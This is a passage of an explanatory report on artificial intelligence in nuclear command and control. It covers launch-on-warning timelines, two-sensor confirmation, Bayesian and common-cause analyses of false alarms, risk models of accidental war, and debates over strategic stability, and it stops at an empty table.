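# AI in nuclear operations: early warning, command and control, response time and human error

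## How a missile warning becomes a decision, and where AI could help

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and pass orders to its nuclear forces. The American version comprises some 250 ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It must meet two competing requirements, described in Cortino and Murphy's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026): the forces must always be able to carry out a launch order from the president, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without such an order.

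Military officials and some analysts argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could help by filtering out false alarms, giving leaders more time and catching human mistakes. Critics respond that AI would make errors of its own, lead people to trust it too much and speed up crises. Much of the debate concerns the half hour between a missile's launch and its impact.

### From satellite to launch order

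*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American launch decision sequence, minute by minute, for a missile fired from Russia. Bruce Blair was a Princeton researcher and co-founder of Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. He wrote from outside the government, so his figures are estimates.

About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust from the missile's engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite immediately sends its data to early-warning crews at several command posts, including NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. By minute four, the crews must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack on North America is under way. *Defensive Watch*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine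 account of Cold War practice, describes NORAD's duty director contacting sensor sites around the world during that interval while the Pentagon's command center opens a conference with the other posts.

If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach, which takes until about minute nine. The head of Strategic Command then has roughly a minute to brief the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences. Between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the crews confirm the attack and update the predicted targets. The president deliberates until about minute 17.

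The president alone decides whether to launch. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule that decision, according to a separate Congressional Research Service note on launch authority. The president proves their identity with a code from a card they carry, and the Pentagon's war room then sends out an order, shorter than a tweet, containing the chosen war plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Missile crews check the order against codes in their own safes. The first land-based missiles leave their silos at about minute 22 and the last at about minute 27, as the first Russian warheads begin to land.

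A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time. Blair's timeline does not cover that case, so the right-hand column below adapts it roughly. It assumes a 15-minute flight, keeps Blair's times for the crews' assessment and the transmission of the order, and shortens only the time available to the president.

| Step | Land-based missile from Russia | Missile from a submarine near the US coast |
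|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | minute 1 | minute 1 |
| Crews report their confidence | by minute 4 | by minute 4 |
| Ground radar detects the missile | minutes 10–15 | within minutes of launch |
| Staff alert and brief the president, who decides | minutes 4–17 | minutes 4–10 |
| The order goes out and the first silo missiles leave | minutes 17–22 | minutes 10–15 |
| First warheads land | minutes 27–30 | about minute 15 |

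The time for alerting, briefing and deciding shrinks from thirteen minutes to six. There may be even less time, because the first warheads need not fall on missile silos. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) pointed out in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that submarine missiles could destroy a large part of the ground sensors and command posts on which the rest of the sequence depends. Some weapons may also produce no warning at all. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines to reach their targets undetected.

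Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely, even for a 30-minute missile flight. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it below ten minutes. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, gave six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, after a briefing that might last 30 seconds. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best. The estimates differ mainly in how much of the half hour they set aside for confirming that the attack is real and for launching missiles in response.

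### Dual phenomenology and the conferences

A satellite alone can mistake something else for a missile. Hart and Goldwater noted that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give off infrared signals similar to a missile's, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. To guard against such errors, the United States requires two independent sensors that rely on different physics to confirm an attack warning, a rule called dual phenomenology. In practice, these are an infrared satellite, which detects heat, and a radar, which tracks solid objects. Sunlight or a fire that the satellite mistakes for a missile should not show up on radar.

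The rule protects against false detections that natural events cause in one sensor. It protects less well against a fault in the computers and links behind the sensors, because such a fault can make a commander's screen show missiles that neither sensor detected. This happened in June 1980, and crews caught the error partly by comparing the screen with the direct sensor feeds.

People sort the signals in stages. Around 1980 there were three levels of conference. Hart and Goldwater reported that from January 1979 to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine "missile display conferences" over sensor readings and sensor adjustments, and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Four cases went up to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. No one had ever convened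 the third level, the "missile attack conference", which would have brought in the president.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues describe much the same filter in its modern form: human analysts who also weigh the international situation, the two-sensor rule, and a conference. They judge a massive US launch against no real threat to be extremely unlikely, and note that staff recognised every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision. Blair was less comfortable, reporting that in the decade before 2018, as more countries tested more missiles, staff had notified presidents of ambiguous threats several times, which had not happened even in the close calls of the Cold War.

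Chambers and colleagues write that a warning must satisfy the two-sensor rule before it counts as a viable threat. In Blair's timeline, however, the president hears a briefing based on satellite data at minute nine or ten, before radar detects the missile. The two accounts are compatible if the first call to the president is provisional. Either way, better software can do little to speed up radar confirmation, because the missile must first fly into the radar's field of view.

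### Launch on warning

The sequence is so compressed because of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. (American officials often prefer the term "launch under attack".) Launch on warning exists because missiles in silos cannot move. If the president waits for the first explosions, many of those missiles may be destroyed and the president may be dead.

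The option developed alongside the sensors. Early-warning radars of the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice, and satellites made the option more robust in the early 1970s, according to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. A later Archive collection (2019) traces how the option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

Submarines at sea do not face the same deadline. In Blair's timeline, they start launching missiles only at minute 35, after Russian warheads have landed, and bombers take eight hours or more. The deadline exists because an attack could destroy the silo missiles and the command system.

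Experts disagree about how strongly the procedure pushes a president towards launching. Blair quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that the military had built a system that drove the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Chambers and colleagues reply that a launch is possible but never the default, that a president can take as long as they wish, and that few circumstances would make a massive launch of silo missiles the logical response to a warning. Both accounts can be right, because a president can be under strong pressure to launch even though the rules don't require it.

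In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, describes four possible outcomes, depending on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. Launching on a false alarm would be a catastrophe, and he thinks failing to answer a real attack because of doubt would be one too. Time pressure, in his view, makes both mistakes more likely. His remedy, which involves no new technology, is an order for a delayed response that the president could cancel within a few hours if the warning proved false.

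Russia would have similarly little time to decide, since American land-based missiles can reach it in less than thirty minutes. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's system as vast, dating from the Cold War and under a single decision-maker, like that of the United States. Russia also reportedly has an automated back-up, "Dead Hand", meant to ensure retaliation if an attack kills the leadership. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware, which makes it easier to add new technology. China has long pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. It is now building the satellites and radars it would need to launch on warning.

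### Three technologies that share the name AI

Debates about AI in NC3 run together three technologies that fail in different ways.

*Rule-based automation* follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. Missile warning has used it for decades. In 1980, satellites compared each hot spot with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches and triggered the warning process when the two were similar. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that early warning still works on rules, with human operators validating the result, and that nuclear planners have favoured systems whose reasoning they can inspect and predict.

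A *machine learning* program derives its rule from examples. To build a classifier for satellite data, engineers would collect many recorded infrared events, label each as a missile launch or something else, and let the program adjust itself until it could tell them apart. It could then estimate the probability that a new event is a launch. Such a program can pick up patterns that no programmer thought to write down. But engineers may be unable to read and check its rule, and it may fail on events unlike its examples.

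*Language models* are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and give advice. They would be better suited to working with reports and options than with raw sensor signals. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that people underestimate the risk these models pose because they can affect nuclear decisions without being installed in NC3. For example, an analyst might use one for an ordinary intelligence assessment that feeds into nuclear planning, and the leaders who rely on that planning may never learn that a model was involved.

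Each of the three could enter the chain at different points:

- At detection and tracking, rules already do the work. Machine learning could classify plumes, combine satellite and radar data faster, and help to separate warheads from decoys.
- At assessment, machine learning could give the crews a probability, and a language model could summarise the political background that they are supposed to weigh.
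- At the conference and briefing, a language model could condense reports and compare options. Chambers and colleagues found a real gap here. In the tightest cases the president would get the assessment by voice or video call, without the kind of visual aids that officials use for hurricanes. A decision-support tool was in development in 2019.
- At the order, rule-based software already composes the launch message once a human has decided. Machine learning could route messages around damaged or jammed links.

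Outside the half hour, machine learning and language models could also search intelligence for signs of a crisis days or months ahead, and machine learning could predict which equipment is about to fail.

Whether AI is already part of NC3 depends on what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner wrote in September 2025 that AI had been integral to nuclear systems for decades, but they included rule-based automation. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, evidently did not include it when he wrote that month that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration of the newest AI has begun. They rely on official statements and on agreements that bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's models into US nuclear research. The agreements cover laboratory research and model evaluation,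 so they are weak evidence about command systems.

### Four claims, and why they are hard to test

Advocates promise four benefits. Each is a claim to be tested, and each needs a different kind of measurement.

1. *Fewer false alarms and missed attacks.* A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening, and a missed attack is a real one that the system fails to report. Saltini and colleagues expect AI that combines data from several sensors to reduce the false alarms. The two errors are linked. Hart and Goldwater described a continuing struggle to keep the sensors sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping the crews with irrelevant signals. Anyone can cut false alarms by making a detector less sensitive, so a real improvement has to lower one error without raising the other.
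2. *More decision time.* This means more minutes for leaders between a confirmed warning and the last moment to act. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that faster analysis could provide them. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, put the aim differently in 2025, when he told Congress that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while a human stayed in the loop. A faster process gives a leader more time only if the leader gets to keep the minutes it saves.
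3. *More reliable command and communications.* The test is whether the right people get the right message when links are failing or under attack. There is room for improvement even in peacetime. Blair reported that in exercises and real incidents key advisers often failed to join the emergency conference in time, and sometimes none of them did.
4. *Fewer human mistakes.* These include errors in maintenance, weapons handling and routine procedure. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance and operator training among the uses of AI here.

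Evidence on all four is scarce, first of all because governments keep so much of NC3 secret. Saltini and colleagues say they had to draw inferences from public documents. For instance, they predict that the next version of a US Navy data link will contain AI, although its manufacturer does not mention AI. Even NORAD kept no log before June 1980 of how often its computers or communications equipment transmitted false information, and its spokesmen could only suggest two or three times a year.

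The other obstacle, which opening every archive would not remove, is that no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. Higgins points out that machine learning therefore has no real data from nuclear conflict to learn from. Engineers can measure how well a program recognises a launch, because missile tests and space launches supply plenty of real plumes, and the thousands of conferences around 1980 show how many harmless events the sensors pick up. But they have no real attack to test it on, with many missiles at once, damaged sensors and an enemy trying to deceive it. Exercises and wargames fill part of the gap. Shanahan considers them crucial but insufficient, because no current model or simulation captures the whole of NC3 in a real crisis.

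## What fewer false alarms and faster processing are worth

If AI cut false alarms tenfold, the risk of a mistaken launch might fall by less than that or not at all, depending on how likely an attack was to begin with, how people treat an alarm they have learned to trust, and whether the sensors can fail together. Governments do not publish the error rates of their warning systems, so the numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative.

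### Moving the alarm threshold

Warning software might score every infrared event for its resemblance to a missile launch and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Launches would mostly score higher than harmless events, but the scores would overlap, so raising the threshold would prevent some false alarms but cause the software to miss more launches. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes the same trade-off for the decision to retaliate, in which lowering the chance of one error raises the chance of the other.

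That holds only while the detector stays the same. A better classifier moves the two groups of scores further apart, so both errors can fall. The illustrative figures in this table assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

| Detector (illustrative) | False alarms | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
| Original with a stricter threshold | 1 day in 100,000 | about 4% |
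| Better classifier with a strict threshold | 1 day in 100,000 | 1% |
| Better classifier with a looser threshold | about 1 day in 30,000 | about 0.5% |

The better classifier needs an average gap between the two groups that is only 9% wider than the original's. Errors this rare come from the far tails of the curves, where a small shift changes the error rate a lot. The gain is therefore also fragile, because an unfamiliar missile or a deliberate deception could narrow the gap by a similar amount. The improvement would also be hard to confirm by testing, since 100,000 days is about 274 years.

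The right threshold for a warning depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) applies a warning model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor. In that model, warning Oahu made sense even though an attack there was improbable, because missing it would have done so much harm. Setting the threshold is harder for nuclear warning, because a false alarm that leads to a launch does about as much harm as anything can.

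### What an alarm means on a calm day and in a crisis

Take the original detector, which catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. How far should anyone believe its alarm? The answer depends on the base rate, meaning how likely an attack was before any sensor reported one. Bayes' rule combines the two. If *b* is the base rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

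0.99*b* / (0.99*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Over ten million calm days with a single attack among them, the system would probably catch the attack, but it would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Over 10,000 crisis days with ten attacks among them, it would catch nearly all ten and give one false alarm.

| Kind of day (illustrative) | Chance of attack that day | Alarm is real, original system | Alarm is real, ten times fewer false alarms |
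|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Tense | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 50% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

On a calm day, the improved system's alarms are still wrong 99 times in 100, so disbelief is still the right response. Crews already reason this way. When false data showed a large Soviet attack in 1979, staff were sceptical from the beginning because US-Soviet tension was low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. In a crisis, an alarm from either system is probably real, so the improvement gives leaders the most information when tension is between these two levels.

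The table also shows that an error in the base rate can outweigh the benefit of a better sensor. Leaders who put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000 will treat an alarm as 91% likely to be real when the correct figure is 9%. AI that exaggerated the signs of a coming war could therefore cancel the benefit of AI that classified plumes well. Nobody can measure the base rate of nuclear attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which applies the rule to US warning systems, cautions that the evidence for such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy".

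The United States used a cruder version of the same reasoning in the past. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis the intelligence already pointed to danger, so one sensor was enough. NORAD even counted an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack. If an attack really is likely, Bayes' rule supports requiring less evidence, but this practice gives up the cross-check between two sensors just when leaders are most inclined to believe a false alarm. There might then be nothing to check a classifier that worked on one sensor's data.

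### How trust can cancel accuracy

The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is the number of false alarms per year multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. If a false alarm occurs on 1 day in 10,000, there is an average of 0.0365 a year. If leaders would launch on 1% of false alarms, there would be one mistaken launch in about 2,700 years. Cutting false alarms tenfold would not change that risk if leaders also became ten times more likely to act on each one.

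A tenfold rise in trust is plausible. On a calm day, the better system's alarm is ten times as credible, at 1% instead of 0.1%, so leaders who raised their trust in exact proportion would cancel the entire gain without misjudging anything. In the crisis example, credibility rises only from 91% to 99%, so the risk would still fall by 89% if leaders adjusted in proportion.

Real leaders may instead use a confidence threshold. A leader who required 95% confidence before launching would hold back after every crisis alarm from the old system but launch after every crisis alarm from the new one, including the false ones. That leader would also respond to real attacks that they would previously have left unanswered. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could lead people to trust the system more than its accuracy justifies.

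Automation might also lower trust. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), threats involving automated nuclear systems added more than 13 percentage points to the public's expectation that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake. That result concerns public opinion about automated launch, so it is weak evidence of how a trained crew would treat warning software.

Crews who met fewer false alarms might take a real one more seriously, a benefit that the multiplication leaves out. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained after the 1979 incident that false alerts were not rare and that he saw a "complacency" in how people handled them.

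### Sensors that fail together

The two-sensor rule is powerful because independent error rates multiply. Two sensors that each err independently on 1 day in 10,000 err together on 1 day in 100 million. But if 1% of each sensor's errors come from software that both share, those errors affect both at once on 1 day in a million, which makes joint errors about 100 times as frequent.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, which Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, define as two or more components failing at the same time through a shared cause. Reliability engineers call the 1% in the example the beta factor. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can defeat the purpose of having a back-up. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, is similarly concerned that digital controls in power plants can make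 safety systems less independent when they share software, networks, power supplies or display stations.

Better classifiers alone do not solve this. If they cut each sensor's own errors tenfold but left the shared software unchanged, joint errors would still occur on about 1 day in a million. The same would be true if one AI model processed both feeds and cut each sensor's total errors tenfold, but raised the portion of errors common to both from 1% to 10%.

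Marsh shows how much the risk of accidental war can depend on whether different kinds of sensor produce false alarms independently. Based on NORAD's records, she assumed one serious false alarm a year. If the president launched on a warning from only one kind of sensor, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year. If both kinds had to give a warning, two separate false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, long enough to carry out a launch order. For a 30-minute missile flight, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is about 0.00005, which gives an expected wait of at least 19,467 years. But if 1% of the yearly alarms affected both kinds of sensor at once, the wait would drop to about a century.

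The true shared portion may well be larger than 1%. Of the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater list for 1979 and the first half of 1980, two began in NORAD's computers or communications equipment rather than in a sensor. Crews could check both alarms against the sensors. In June 1980 they had another clue, because the faulty chip inserted false missile counts at random and different command posts saw different attacks. A software error that gave every post the same plausible picture would not have provided that clue.

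Buying AI from different companies might not restore independence either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation comes from measuring all three models against the same outcomes, since an outcome that surprised everyone may have pushed their errors in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing which wrong answers the models chose. On one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong. These results come from question-answering and forecasting, so they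 apply more directly to AI that assesses a political crisis than to AI that classifies infrared plumes.

### Seconds of processing, minutes of people

Marsh also estimated how long each step takes after the launch of a land-based missile. Her figures are from 1985, but they show how much of the time depends on computers, on physics and on people.

| Step | Marsh's estimate |
|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch and reports where it came from | about 2 minutes |
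| Computers label it a threat or no threat | about 30 seconds |
| Wait until radar detects the missile | 3–7 minutes |
| NORAD's commander states high or low confidence | about 30 seconds |
| Conferences | 1–2 minutes each, partly overlapping |
| Launch order goes out and crews carry it out | 3–6 minutes |

This leaves the president 14 to 21 minutes, longer than most later estimates. If the missile is launched from a submarine, the president has at most three minutes and sometimes none.

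If AI made the 30-second computer step instantaneous, a president with 17 minutes would have 3% more time. A president who waits for radar confirmation might not benefit even from that, because the wait would just be half a minute longer. Faster software helps only when it shortens a step that the other steps depend on, such as reaching the president and the advisers, which takes about five minutes in Blair's timeline.

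The larger benefit may come from dismissing false alarms quickly. In their appendix, Barrett and colleagues assume that crews most likely take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve a routine alarm. Their model gives the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out as e^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the time available and *y* is the average resolution time. This table uses their most likely values for the time available to the United States when it launches on warning, which are 20.25 minutes for a land-based missile and 3.25 minutes for a submarine-launched one. The two shorter resolution times are illustrative.

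| Average time to resolve an alarm | Unresolved at the deadline, land-based missile | Unresolved at the deadline, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 minutes | 0.3% | 40% |
| 3 minutes | 0.1% | 34% |
| 1.75 minutes | under 0.01% | 16% |

Halving the whole process would help a great deal, while saving half a minute helps only modestly in the hardest case. The gain from halving the process is a better argument for AI decision support than faster detection is, provided the software dismisses only false alarms. The formula rests on mathematical convenience rather than records of how long crews took. If the president insists on two kinds of sensor, faster resolution would make no difference in a submarine attack, because the model's most likely time for one is practically zero.

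In one such case, the Pentagon's command center phoned William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 with a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom later wrote of wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

Waiting can also help show that an alarm is false. Marsh points out that if the system predicts an impact in 10 minutes and leaders are still conferring after 15, there was probably no launch. Leaders who decided sooner would lose that check.

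### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of war from alarm records. The main American data are NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983, which Marsh obtained. Missile display conferences over possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. There were two threat assessment conferences, the next level up, each year from 1978 to 1980 and none in the other years.

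Marsh attributes the rising count to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise does not mean that the sensors got worse. This matters for the estimates because some researchers have treated each conference as a chance of war. Marsh criticised Sennott and Crissey for doing so in a 1984 paper, and for assuming that retaliation followed automatically if an alarm lasted too long. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) concluded that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

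Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model of accidental war between the United States and Russia using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of routes that could each cause the war on their own. As an illustration, one serious false alarm a year, a 2% chance that it reaches the president and a one-in-three chance of a launch if it does would give a yearly risk of about 0.7%.

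The researchers ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from a range of values. They took the alarm rates from the 1977–83 counts and assumed that Russia's system behaved like the American one. They treated one major crisis in 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days, as most likely. The mean estimate for the chance of accidental nuclear war was 2% per year, the median was 0.9%, and the 90% range ran from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that no leader would believe an alarm in calm times, the mean fell to 1%.

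About half of the estimated risk therefore comes from crises, although the model's inputs imply that the two countries spend only about 0.16% of the time in one, or roughly half a day per year on average. In this model, an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. Much of the value of any warning software would then depend on how it performs during crises, for which there is almost no data.

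The chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm is the input that matters most for the argument about AI, and it is also the weakest. The researchers had only one case from a calm period, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, when Russia's leaders considered a response and decided against it. They had no cases from crises, and let the probability there range from 0 to 100%. The alarm counts were already thirty years old, because NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. The researchers thought some of their probabilities were too high, but the model also omitted many possible failures. They advised readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to the exact results.

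No accidental nuclear war occurred from 1975 to 2012, but statistically that rules out little more than an average risk above 8% a year.

In this model, cutting false alarms reduces the risk less than proportionally. This comes from the statistics, although it resembles the effect of misplaced trust. The researchers estimated the chance that a serious alarm reaches the president from the number of past alarms that did not. Their formula gives an average chance of about 3% after 30 such alarms, and 20% after three. Fewer alarms provide less evidence that crews handle them well, so the estimate rises even if the crews behave exactly as before.

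The same model estimates the effect of larger gains in time that don't require AI. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, a submarine missile would take as long to arrive as a land-based one, and the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one country did so, the risk would fall to 0.5%. Keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time would also lower it to about 0.5%.

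A better missile classifier would not affect some routes to war. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's later study for the research organisation RAND, includes conflicts that begin when one side mistakes a training exercise for an attack or a provocation. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) counts deliberate escalation and conventional wars as well as false alarms, and estimates that the chance of nuclear war over 66 years was above 50%. Spread evenly, that is slightly more than 1% a year, which is close to the Barrett model's median. The agreement means little because the two figures cover different dangers.

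In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that the methods engineers use for reactors and spaceflight could help find unnoticed paths to nuclear war, but that applying them to deterrence is difficult and needs much more research. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) later collected 60 historical events that might have led to nuclear war for *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. They gave no overall probability, because experts disagree about how close each event came.

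## Whether states would use the gains for caution

If AI gave leaders better warning and a few more minutes, they could use both to check an alarm or to launch with more confidence. Their choice would depend largely on whether they thought their forces would survive an attack. Strategic stability rests mainly on both rivals having a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Neither can then disarm the other by striking first, so neither has a strong reason to rush.

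Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, finds logical arguments both that AI would weaken stability and that it would not (*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, 2026). He finds no empirical evidence yet to decide between them.

### The case that better information lets leaders wait

The optimists' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

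- Leaders feel pressure to launch early because an attack could destroy their weapons, or cut them off from their forces, before they respond.
- AI can make warning more accurate and keep communications working under attack.
- Leaders who have such warning and communications will be more confident that they can wait and still retaliate.
- They will therefore be less inclined to launch early.

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argue in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. They suggest using it to make warning more accurate, find weak points in a state's own NC3, and check satellite images for violations of arms-control agreements. They would always keep a human in the loop for targeting and launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp similarly expect better detection and more resilient second-strike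 forces to strengthen deterrence. An attacker has less hope of a successful surprise if it expects the other side to detect its missiles.

The third premise is stronger for communications than for warning. Better warning does not protect missiles in silos. It helps a president dismiss a false alarm, but if the alarm is real, it also gives the president a sounder basis for launching before the silos are hit. Better communications make waiting less risky, because orders can still reach submarines after the first explosions. Even James Johnson's largely pessimistic article, *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, suggests that AI could help defend command links against jamming and cyberattack, and that drones could relay messages when satellites fail.

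A case from 1962 shows how the same information could support either caution or haste. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, recounts that American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which American leaders had planned to bomb and invade the island. O'Brien thinks software that quickly connected such evidence would be invaluable in a crisis. It might have warned the planners that an invasion force could face nuclear weapons, but it might also have persuaded them to bomb sooner, before the warheads were ready.

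Horowitz gives several reasons to expect caution. Extra time lets people deliberate instead of making snap judgements, and leaders generally dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. Militaries also want weapons that work, which makes them wary of software they cannot fully test.

### The case that saved time becomes speed

Pessimists doubt that leaders would keep the extra minutes. Armed forces are adopting AI for conventional war largely to act faster than their opponents. Horowitz describes how a state that feared losing such a war before it had time to think might adopt launch on warning, or give lower commanders advance authority to launch. Conventional military AI could then use up the time that AI in NC3 had saved. He also gives the counterargument that nuclear war plans already assume that a conventional war is going badly and that time is short.

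Johnson worries more about false confidence. Leaders are careful partly because they don't know what an adversary will do, and a program that seemed to predict the adversary's actions could make them less careful. Between 2004 and 2008, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested a program called RAID, which forecast the movements of enemy ground forces up to five hours ahead, more accurately and faster than human planners. Such success might lead commanders to trust forecasts about a nuclear rival, although they would have almost no past cases to check them against. Johnson bases this part of his argument on psychology and military doctrine, and he gives no example of a state that took a nuclear risk because of such a tool.

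Countries may also want different things from the same improvement. According to Johnson, Chinese planners fear a disarming American strike, so they worry most about missing an attack, while the United States generally puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. A better classifier lets its owner reduce either error. China could use the whole gain to catch more attacks, which might reassure its leaders but would not reduce false alarms.

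Rivals would respond as well. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) describes a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The other state might copy the technology, change its military doctrine, or look for ways to deceive or disrupt the new system. Saltini (2023) warned in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* that fear of falling behind could push the nuclear powers into a race. Johnson adds that competition could lead them to install AI before they have tested it properly.

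War games provide some evidence that people would exploit a weakness in a rival's command system. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics from several countries. Many players who could use a cyber weapon against the opponent's NC3 did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with such a weapon launched a nuclear attack. The games tested cyber vulnerabilities in general, so they are relevant to AI only if AI creates new vulnerabilities.

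There is less sign of a race in the United States. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on NC3 cybersecurity continues.

A rival also has no reason to fear software that only filters out false alarms, since the rival would be the victim of a mistaken launch. But outsiders can't easily see what software does. A system that combines satellite and radar data to recognise an attack may look much like one that uses the same data to find the rival's missiles.

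### AI that threatens hidden forces

A second-strike capability depends heavily on weapons that an enemy cannot find, mainly truck-mounted missiles and submarines at sea. Horowitz explains how AI might help find them. Drones could watch large areas continuously while software combined their images with other intelligence to follow mobile launchers almost in real time. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to patrol.

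Horowitz doubts that this would be enough for a successful attack. The attacker has to send each launcher's position to a weapon, and the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after a half-hour missile flight. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily send signals through water. Covering even a known chokepoint would take a great many sensors. An attacker also cannot rehearse against the real target, as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani note in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. Rodriguez summarizes them as saying that this makes confidence in a first strike nearly impossible.

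A state can feel unsafe long before its rival is able to disarm it. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (illustrative) | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
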